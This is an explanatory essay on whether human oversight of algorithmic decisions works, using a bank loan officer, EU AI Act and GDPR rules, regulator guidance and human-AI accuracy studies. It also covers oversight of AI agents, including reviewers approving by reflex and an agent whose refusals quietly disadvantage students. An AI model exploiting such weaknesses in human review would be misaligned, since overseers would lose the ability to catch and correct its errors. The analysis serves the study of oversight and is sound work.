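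- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do what the role is for.

They argue that the first three make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and also has fitting intentions. A saboteur could be fully responsible for what happens and still be a terrible overseer, because they lack those intentions.

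Oversight can become nominal in different ways, depending on which condition is missing. Suppose first that the officer reads each file carefully and knows which refusals are wrong, but her "overturn" button sends the case to an inbox nobody opens. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". An unattractive option still counts as real, so she would keep her causal power if she had to fill in a long form to overturn a refusal. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with people overseeing a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less connected to a crash. They also felt less knowledgeable, which suggests that taking away people's power may also weaken their understanding of the situation.

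If the override button works but the officer sees only a name, a score and the word "refuse", she can change any decision, but only by guessing. If ten of the 200 refusals are wrong and she overturns ten at random, she will on average correct 0.5 errors and create 9.5 new ones.

Even with the full file and a working button, an overseer might be clicking without reading by four in the afternoon. Sterz and colleagues treat this as a loss of self-control, along with severe sleep deprivation and drunkenness. If a job is so dull that a normal person can't keep her mind on it, the oversight is ineffective however conscientious she is. The remedy is probably to redesign the job, since telling her to concentrate would do little.

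The last officer has the power, the knowledge and the concentration, but the bank pays her by the number of files she closes. Or she may have to both prevent bad loans and protect applicants from unfair refusals. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who must invite only the best candidates while correcting a program's unfairness. Making the officer justify each override could make her more careful, but it could also lead her to stop overriding.

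These failures usually occur together. Having under two and a half minutes per file undermines several conditions at once, because the officer gets tired, reads less and has no time to investigate what looks odd. The conditions are good for diagnosing such problems but less useful for certifying that oversight works, because someone still has to decide how much knowledge is "sufficient" and which intentions are "fitting". Sterz and colleagues consider this vagueness necessary, since a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. They also find that the EU's AI Act covers the first three conditions much more directly than the fourth.

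Another objection is that all four conditions describe one person. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professional expertise develops through relationships with colleagues, developers and the people whom decisions affect. Our officer may have learned to recognize a bad refusal from an older colleague, or from applicants who came back to argue. A bank that gave her a better screen but cut those contacts could make her a worse overseer. The paper draws mainly on studies of professional work, so it is uncertain how much these contacts help overseers catch errors, but losing them could plausibly weaken oversight while all four conditions still appear to hold.

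### Several layers of overseers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, presents a framework that defines oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce risk. The framework assesses oversight by how much less likely and less severe it makes harm. The overseer's characteristics matter because they contribute to that result.

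They also distribute the work among at least three layers. At the bank, the loan officer would belong to the real-time layer, which corrects single outputs before they do harm. An analyst in the systemic layer would study months of refusals and retrain the model or change its cut-off. A compliance officer would enforce legal and contractual duties. The loan officer can notice one applicant's parental leave, and the analyst can see that the model refuses far too many self-employed people, but neither can see what the other sees, so each needs a way to warn the other.

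The framework breaks epistemic access into three questions: whether the right information is available, whether the overseer detects it and whether she interprets it correctly. If the record of parental leave is missing from the officer's screen, the bank would need to add the data. If the record is there but buried on page nine, it would need to improve the display, and if she sees the fall in income but takes it for a lost job, it would need to train her. The framework also splits intervention into whether the person is able to act and whether the action is feasible at that moment.

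Gaube and colleagues turned this into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's duties exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the checking to the other. The trials suggest the template helps people notice gaps in a plan, but they didn't test whether overseers then caught more errors.

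### Whether the machine can consult her

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe these arrangements with a tool from the theory of computation called an oracle machine. This is a program that can pause, pass a question to an outside source (the "oracle") and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A query to her is "real" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. She can also stop the machine, but stopping doesn't count as an output. This gives three kinds of set-up:

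- Trivial monitoring: the machine makes no real queries. The officer can let a refusal go out or halt it, but nothing she does can turn it into a loan.
- Endpoint action: the machine makes one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. The officer sees the proposal and chooses "refuse" or "grant".
- Involved interaction: the machine makes more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. It might ask the officer whether a gap in earnings was parental leave, recalculate, and then ask what could stand in for a missing credit history.

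Computer scientists call the second a many-one reduction and the third a Turing reduction. The difference matters because of what the person gets to see. In an endpoint action, let t(x) be whatever the machine shows the officer about applicant *x*, and let *f* be the way she turns what she sees into a decision. The decision is then

d(x) = f(t(x)).

If two applicants produce the same display, so that t(x) = t(y), a consistent officer must treat them the same, even if they differ in ways the display doesn't show. When the display is only a score, she can contribute only her own rule for which scores to refuse, and the bank could program that rule. Chiodo and colleagues similarly conclude that a lender whose staff looked only at an agency's credit score was doing trivial monitoring, although the process resembled an endpoint action.

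They favour involved interaction for safety because it gives the person more chances to contribute knowledge and to spot trouble early. But long exchanges also bring fatigue and more opportunities for bias. A developer could also pad the process with pointless questions or ignore the answers, and it is hard to prove from outside that the person's contribution matters. One partial check is to change an answer and see whether the result changes, which is close to the test for tracking.

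The formalism probably undervalues the power to stop a machine. The value of that power depends on what happens when the machine does nothing. If a machine is about to injure someone, a person who can only halt it may be a sufficient safeguard. But halting a loan refusal is nearly worthless, because the applicant still has no loan.

Chiodo and colleagues also see an unavoidable trade-off, because the arrangement that gives the officer the most influence also makes it hardest to tell whether her input or the machine's caused a wrong refusal. If she makes a single choice at the end, it is fairly clear what she decided. Ten yes-or-no exchanges allow up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) paths, and each answer can change the next question.

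Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" seems too strong, because the argument conflates predicting a process with explaining it afterwards. An investigator can use a log to see which of the 1,024 paths the exchange took. Since an oracle machine is deterministic apart from the human answers, the investigator could also change one answer and rerun the machine, at least until it reached a question the officer had never answered. The trade-off is more convincing for chatbots and other systems whose responses vary from run to run.

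If an officer saw only a score, her choice may be easy to identify, but blaming her for it would make her a moral crumple zone. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might instead divide liability among everyone who raised the risk. UK courts did this with employers when nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused a worker's cancer.

### The objection from speed and scale

All these accounts seem to require more attention than a busy organisation can provide. If a proper review of a refusal takes 20 minutes, one officer can do 24 a day, so the bank needs more than eight officers for its 200 daily refusals, which is expensive but possible. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with limited human input, and its work is much harder to review because each step may depend on the one before. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help if the agent has to wait for approval every few seconds.

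*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers worn down by repeated requests start approving them by reflex, possibly long before any visible failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as code and experiments.

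Even with unlimited time to review each decision, an overseer can miss a pattern across them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each refusal of a meeting has a good reason, such as a full diary or a peripheral topic. Over a week, though, most of the people it turns away are students, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. The research leader cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern, but she could have approved every refusal without noticing it.

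They reply by attaching oversight to the rules that govern the agent. A person specifies in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a case back. She later inspects what happened and revises the rules. At the bank, the rules might forbid the agent from refusing applicants only because they lack a credit history, and require it to refer every applicant whose income recently fell to the officer. This fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that control doesn't require a decision at the moment of action. But as Baum and colleagues acknowledge, the rules provide control only if some mechanism can make the agent follow them.

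The person who set the rules must then answer for a bad result even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. Answering for the result means explaining and justifying it, which is separate from deserving blame.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives a practical test for choosing between the two kinds of oversight. If a competent reviewer would need more time than is available, the machine should act alone within limits that people have set beforehand, instead of waiting for approval.

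Oversight can also cover only a sample of decisions. Suppose the officer properly reviews 24 random refusals a day and lets the other 176 go out. If 5% of refusals are wrong, there are ten errors a day, and her sample contains 1.2 of them on average. Provided she recognises wrong refusals when she reviews them, after 20 working days she will have found about 24 errors in 480 refusals. That is enough to estimate the error rate as roughly 3% to 7%, which helps in deciding whether to change the model. However, she never reviews the cases of 88% of wrongly refused applicants. Rare problems are also easy to miss, since a group that makes up 1% of refusals would contribute only about five cases to the month's sample.

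As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, oversight by objectives and aggregate results "scales and sees individual harm late". The delay is the main drawback of this approach. It may be acceptable if a refused applicant can easily appeal, but not if the decision does immediate and permanent damage.

Reviewing suspicious cases would catch more errors than reviewing a random sample. Sterz and colleagues suggest a tool that sets aside the obviously fair decisions and leaves the rest to a person. The officer would then see only the cases the tool leaves her, and the tool may miss the same errors as the model, so the bank should also send her some cases at random. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds support for selective oversight but no settled answer to when people should intervene, which cases they should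 see first or who should review them.

### Accuracy, or authority and understanding

The accounts disagree about whether the loan officer is an overseer. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Kevin Baum and Johann Laux regard a person whose approval is necessary for an output as part of the process that produces it. For them, oversight comes from someone outside the process who can correct it, and routine approval does not count. Chiodo and colleagues would instead involve the officer more deeply. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to hold both roles, which seems sensible if someone else checks the decisions she helped to make.

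A more consequential dispute is whether an overseer has to be good at finding errors. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, control is about reasons and responsibility, and a system under control can still do the wrong thing. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, calls for the reviewer's success rate to be measured or stated as an assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes testing reviewers with planted faults, and holds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. Sterz and colleagues fall in between, since they define the purpose of oversight as reducing risk but state their conditions for it in terms of the overseer.

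An overseer can have authority and understanding without being accurate. Suppose our officer meets all four conditions reasonably well and can explain the decisions she is responsible for, but catches 30% of wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 5% of right ones. If ten of 200 refusals are wrong, she corrects three and wrongly overturns nine or ten, which raises the number of wrong decisions from ten to about 16.

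A reviewer can also make accurate decisions without understanding them. Suppose the bank tells her to overturn every refusal where the income field is blank, and this fixes eight of the ten errors without reversing any correct decisions. She doesn't know why the rule works. Her results are excellent, but a line of code could replace her, and whoever wrote the rule has more control over the model than she does.

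Which of these the bank should want depends on why it employs her. *Don't blame me* similarly argues that overseers who are there to prevent ethically bad outcomes need understanding and real influence, which may matter less if the aim is only better performance. If the bank wants someone who can give an applicant reasons and answer for the decision, she mostly needs authority and understanding. She can do that job even if she is sometimes wrong, as judges are.

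Some refusals may contain no error to find. Kozlovski argues that the relevant reasons, properly weighed, don't always favour a single option, and a borderline loan could be one of these cases. Even when there is a right answer, the bank never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. But it can check whether the model misread a payslip, and it can plant such mistakes in the officer's files to see how many she catches. The bank needs to know this if it tells applicants that she protects them from the model's errors, and it can't infer it from her authority or training.

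## Legal texts: what the rules ask of the overseer

European law will soon require a bank like this one to give its loan officer training and authority. Statutes and official guidance record what lawmakers believed an overseer could do when they made her a safeguard, and researchers can compare that belief with how people perform.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The Act's main list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes judging people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it. Oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The overseer therefore has to deal with the problems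 that better data and testing failed to remove, which probably include the errors that are hardest to spot.

The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the overseer do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first column below summarizes them from the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, and the second applies them to the bank.

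| Ability | For the loan officer | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants, and notice when it starts refusing more of them | How much she must understand, and how many anomalies she may miss |
| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Remember at the 180th file that "refuse" may be wrong | Whether awareness changes her decisions |
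| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 0.7 measures | Whether the available explanations help |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Grant the loan | What an override costs her in time or reputation |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the refusals | What happens to applicants while it is halted |

A provider can build an override and a stop button into its software, but it can't ensure that an officer it has never met understands the system. It can only supply manuals, warnings and explanations. Since Article 14 requires the provider to *enable* her to understand, the provider could comply while she understands very little.

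Ability (b) is the clearest sign that lawmakers knew about the problem. The article names automation bias and singles out systems that give people recommendations, like the bank's. But it only requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of the bias. Green (2022) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that studies have found the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output. An officer who is aware of the bias can therefore still trust the bank's system too much.

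Lawmakers required more than one overseer for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. The benefit shrinks if both compare the same two blurry photographs. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, a false match can deprive someone of their liberty, but the rule doesn't apply there if EU or national law considers double-checking disproportionate.

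### The deployer's duties and when they start

The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The bank must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a serious enough risk. Applicants have a right to know that the bank uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, though this article gives them no right to know how often the officer disagrees with the system.

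Neither article limits the number of files an officer handles, so neither expressly rules out giving an officer 2 minutes and 24 seconds per applicant. The provider chooses the oversight measures before the system goes on sale, when it may not know how many refusals the bank will generate. The bank is then free to organise its own staff. A regulator could reasonably argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the article doesn't mention time.

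None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers had planned to apply the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026, then postponed them that summer. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gave its final approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

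- 2 December 2027 for systems used for the purposes in Annex III, such as the bank's.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products that already have their own safety rules.

The amendments did not change the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers, as the consolidated text in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. Articles 14 and 26 have no record of enforcement, so any claim that they make oversight work is a prediction.

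### "Solely automated" decisions

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. The GDPR is the EU's main privacy law, and Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

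Human involvement therefore matters at two points under Article 22. If a person takes a real part in the decision, the article does not apply. If no one does, and an exception makes the automated decision lawful, a person may have to review it afterwards on request. Green objects that this later review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom will not know they can ask for it.

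If the bank can show that its officer takes part in each refusal, applicants lose the specific protections of Article 22, including the right to demand another human review. This gives the bank an incentive to hire someone just to click "confirm", which is the cheapest way to escape the rule. In their guidelines on the article, European data protection authorities warn that an organisation can't avoid it by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". They expect the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

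In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it even harder to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to a human. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. On that view, the lender could point to a human decision-maker and SCHUFA could deny deciding anything, so neither would owe her the protections of Article 22. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, Article 22 therefore applies even when a human makes the final decision, if the outcome mainly depends on an automatically generated score.

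This is close to Chiodo and colleagues' conclusion about lenders whose staff look only at a credit score. It is also more demanding than asking whether a person was present, because it concerns what determined the outcome. But dependence is hard to prove. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, but frequent agreement alone doesn't show that the decisions depended on the score. Better evidence would come from giving officers the same files with different scores and seeing whether their decisions changed.

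The ruling is also relevant to Universal Credit advances, although EU rulings made after Brexit do not bind British courts, which may still take them into account. DWP's caseworkers never see the fraud model's score, so their refusals can't depend on it in the way a lender's might. But the model does determine whose payment waits for a check. Whether that selection is itself a significant decision is a separate question, which the Dutch data protection authority has examined closely.

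### Regulators' tests for a token human

That authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised the Dutch government that agencies may use automated risk selection without specific legislation if they have dealt with the risk of discrimination and "meaningful human intervention" follows. In August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked the Dutch tax authority for a plan to check its selection tools against these requirements. A person must meaningfully intervene before significant consequences follow, and being selected must not automatically have other significant consequences. By that standard, the extra day that honest claimants wait for a flagged advance could count as a significant consequence.

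According to the tax authority, Belastingdienst, one of the regulator's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate that it did. These are different failures, but a regulator who sees only the records can't distinguish an agency that has excellent caseworkers and no records to prove it from one whose staff approve everything.

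*Meaningful Human Intervention*, a March 2025 consultation draft from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sets out questions for judging whether human intervention is meaningful, under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. A fraud model might flag a huge sum that a person would recognise as a misplaced comma, or an address field left empty because the claimant's address is protected. If the assessor has no room to consider such things, the decision may still count as solely automated. The draft's questions therefore include whether assessors have more information than the algorithm and whether they can correct its data.

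Other questions concern how the presentation of cases can influence an assessor. A risk score shown in red can suggest guilt, and whatever she sees first can anchor her judgment. Even a list sorted alphabetically by city can make someone from Amsterdam more likely to be investigated than someone from Zoetermeer. The draft suggests discouraging routine approval by adding random cases that the algorithm did not select, as DWP does.

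The questions about process, which come closest to the loan officer's problem, cover how long an assessor has for each case, whether she has a daily quota and what happens if she disagrees with the algorithm. At Poland's public employment offices, a trainer reportedly warned advisers against correcting a profiling tool's results because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The advisers had the authority to override the results but rarely did. The draft also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its assessors not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

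The final guidance came out in July 2025 with the same four headings. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it does not settle what counts as a "decision" or when an effect is significant. The draft states that it isn't a checklist and that context is decisive. This is reasonable, since no single review time would suit both a parking fine and a custody case, but it leaves an organisation with dozens of good questions and no standard for judging whether its oversight is sufficient.

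In its September 2025 briefing, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, defines oversight by its results. It calls oversight "meaningful" if active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible positive impact, for example by preventing harm. The briefing disclaims any legal interpretation, and its definition of "meaningful" would be hard to use as a legal test. A conscientious officer who reads every file but makes decisions slightly less accurate would not meet it, though she might well pass the Dutch questions, most of which concern the conditions she works under.

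EDPS also lists assumptions that it considers wrong or too optimistic, including that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, that explanations reliably improve oversight, and that human oversight can make up for a defective algorithm. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it proposes a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should treat the system as though it were acting by itself and then apply effective human oversight. This is somewhat circular, because the presumption applies where the existing human check is weak, and the remedy is a human check that works. But it would at least stop an organisation from treating a signature as evidence that someone made a decision.

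Both regulators are interested in how often people override the machine. The Dutch draft treats the rate as a starting point for investigation, which seems right. A Spanish audit found that police followed a domestic violence tool in 95% of cases, which the EDPS says may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about independent judgment. Turning the rate into a target would be a mistake. Suppose a machine is right in 990 of 1,000 decisions, and a manager who wants to look compliant expects staff to override 5% of them. Even if the staff catch all ten errors, the other 40 overrides turn correct decisions into wrong ones, and accuracy falls from 99% to 96%. The Dutch draft also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation slips misleading data or wrong outputs into the queue. This is better because it directly measures how often staff catch errors.

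### Britain and Canada

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act moves "meaningful" from guidance into statute, but also relaxes the rules for decisions that fail the test. Organisations may generally take significant decisions by machine if they inform people, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

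Ministers can also make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. That may give businesses useful certainty, but a minister could declare a procedure meaningful without any evidence that the people in it change wrong decisions. The procedure would then count as meaningful in law even if they never did. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has examined more broadly what regulation might be needed to protect human rights as people develop and use AI. Its inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, took oral evidence in February 2026.

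Canada's federal directive on automated decisions is blunter. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, it requires specific points for human intervention in decisions likely to have a high or very high impact, and "the final decision must be made by a human". An auditor can easily check this by seeing who decided, but the passage doesn't require that person to be good at making the decision.

The EU's privacy rules may change too. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a broader package on data and privacy law was still in the legislative process when the Council approved the AI amendments.

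### Green's charge against oversight policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court cases about controversial American risk tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted them by their central principle:

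| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The counts may not represent the world's laws, because Green searched for recent legislation and followed up news stories and academic papers, and the ten American documents make up most of the discretion group. The argument doesn't depend on the proportions, though. Green's first criticism is that all three approaches assume people have an ability that the evidence does not support. Organisations can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if people can tell when the algorithm is wrong, and Green reads most studies as showing that they can't do so reliably. "Meaningful"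 input usually means that the person can override the algorithm, understands it and weighs all the relevant information. Green argues that the power to override often makes decisions worse, that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

The second charge is that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, at sentencing. It relied on judges' discretion and required a written list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it may only accompany sentences judges would have reached anyway, and that it must influence some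 sentences if it is to improve sentencing. This slightly overstates the dilemma, since a score could properly affect one defendant's sentence and make no difference to another's. But Green is right that the court answered doubts about the tool's accuracy by relying on judges, without evidence that they could correct its mistakes.

Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it only a "second opinion" when critics complained. Green argues that describing an algorithm in both ways lets an agency take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame frontline staff for its failures. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify both the algorithm and any human oversight of it with evidence.

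Defenders of the AI Act can point out that it names automation bias, lists the abilities an overseer should have, and requires training, authority and support. This answers the complaint about rubber stamps well, but Green had already placed the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act among the documents that require *meaningful* input. The criticism of those documents is that nobody has shown how to produce the abilities they call for, and a more detailed list doesn't solve that problem.

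The Act is easier to defend against the second charge. Article 14 sits alongside separate requirements for the system itself, including its data, accuracy and robustness, so a provider can't lawfully excuse a bad model by pointing to an overseer. How well this works will depend on enforcement. If regulators find it easier to check that a bank has appointed a trained officer than to test its model, the officer may still end up serving as an excuse for a bad model.

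### Whether supervision makes people trust a system

Green's second charge implies that people accept an algorithm more readily when they hear that a human supervises it. Waldman and Martin tested a similar claim in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022). They gave participants short descriptions of public decisions, varied the details, and asked how legitimate each decision seemed. Including a human in the loop raised the ratings even when the decisions were likely to cause significant errors. The increase was largest for important decisions, such as those about parole, policing and health care.

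This supports the worry about false reassurance, with some limits. Participants were judging brief descriptions, and someone whose own parole depended on the system might be harder to reassure. Legitimacy is also not quite the same as trust. People can think a human should take part in a parole decision because she can give reasons and take responsibility, even if they don't believe she will make it more accurate. A sharper experiment would tell participants how many errors the supervisor catches. If approval stayed just as high when she caught almost none, it would be clear that her mere presence reassured them.

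A bank has a commercial reason to advertise its loan officer's oversight whether or not she catches any errors, and the law gives it only a weak reason to find out if she does. Under Articles 14 and 26, applicants are owed an overseer with training, authority and support, but these rules can't guarantee that anyone is able to do the job. An officer who meets every requirement in Article 26 might still catch only one wrong refusal in ten. Regulators could close that gap by reading the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring evidence of the share of wrong refusals she catches, as well as a description of her post.

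## Experiments on accuracy: do people and algorithms together beat either alone?

A bank could test whether its loan officer improves on its model by using old applications whose right answers it knows. One group of people would judge the applications unaided, and another would judge them after seeing the model's output. The bank would then compare the second group's accuracy with that of the unaided group and of the model alone. Researchers have made this three-way comparison more than a hundred times, with tasks ranging from reading medical scans to estimating house prices.

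*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that varied the task but kept the interface, participant pool and algorithm's accuracy the same. The tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

| Task | People alone | Algorithm alone | People shown its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
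| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, participants would have done better to copy the algorithm. For every 100 reviews, they changed four more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, participants raised accuracy from the algorithm's 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, and more if they spoiled any of its right answers. In both experiments people and the algorithm together beat people alone, so a researcher who made only that comparison would have called both results a success.

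### The pooled results

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, algorithms alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. Some experiments measured accuracy and others speed or quality, so the researchers converted each difference into a common unit, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

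On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the algorithm. The bird and hotel-review tasks fit this explanation, because the algorithm was equally accurate at both. In other cases, the break-even formula suggests a further reason, which is that a weaker algorithm leaves people more errors to fix and fewer right answers to wrongly overrule. The finding is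 a difficulty for human oversight, because an organisation has most reason to adopt an algorithm where it outperforms the staff.

There was also a statistically significant difference between kinds of task. Choosing between fixed options, as an overseer usually does, produced losses (*g* = −0.27). Creating something, such as a text or an image, produced an average gain (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons this could have been chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea for a picture and the machine can fill in routine detail, whereas in most decision tasks both make the whole decision. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

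An average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system, because about 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. The baseline is also demanding, because it is whichever of the person or the algorithm did better alone, and researchers learn which that was only after the experiment. An organisation has to choose beforehand, and if it doesn't know which is better, it may reasonably prefer the combination as insurance against choosing the worse one.

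### Later pooled analyses

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, judge whether they qualified and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, which had almost no overlap with the earlier set.

| Average *g* for people with AI | Experiments from 2020–23 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
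|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses found the same main pattern. The larger loss in the newer one doesn't show that teamwork is getting worse, because the confidence intervals overlap and removing outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

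Only 171 of the 1,955 newer comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest can show that a tool helps its users, but not whether people using the tool do better than the tool alone. The automated method could also have introduced mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent from a different model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it sampled and found no wrong figures in the extracted data. These checks were small, but the second agent's results suggest that gross errors in the figures are unlikely.

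Pooled results from medicine are similar. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that the pair rarely beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone, according to the abstract that Fitton (2025) reproduced in a forum post. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. This counts against making people commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, at least where accuracy is the only aim.

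Evidence on language models in medicine is still limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two of them showed an average improvement of 4.88 percentage points in combined diagnosis and treatment scores over clinicians alone. But the predicted range for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, too wide to indicate whether collaboration would help. In studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results.

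### Risk scores and race

Average accuracy can also hide who bears the errors. Some judges in the United States see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, an early experiment on how people use such scores, Green and Chen (2019) asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to predict defendants' risk. Some participants also saw the prediction of a machine-learning model trained on historical data from the US Department of Justice. The researchers paid participants for accurate predictions and afterwards asked them how well they and the model had done.

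Even with the model's advice, participants predicted less accurately than the model did alone. They also judged both their own accuracy and the model's poorly. They used the advice differently depending on race, which raised their risk predictions for black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. The Berkman Klein Center (2018), a research centre at Harvard, summarised this as evidence of "inaccurate and biased responses".

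The result on race matters because most fairness audits examine the model, and testing the scores alone misses any disparity that arises when people read them. Here, the people reading the scores added bias to any already in the model. Green and Chen concluded that anyone using risk scores should test how the scores affect real decisions instead of relying on their accuracy in theory.

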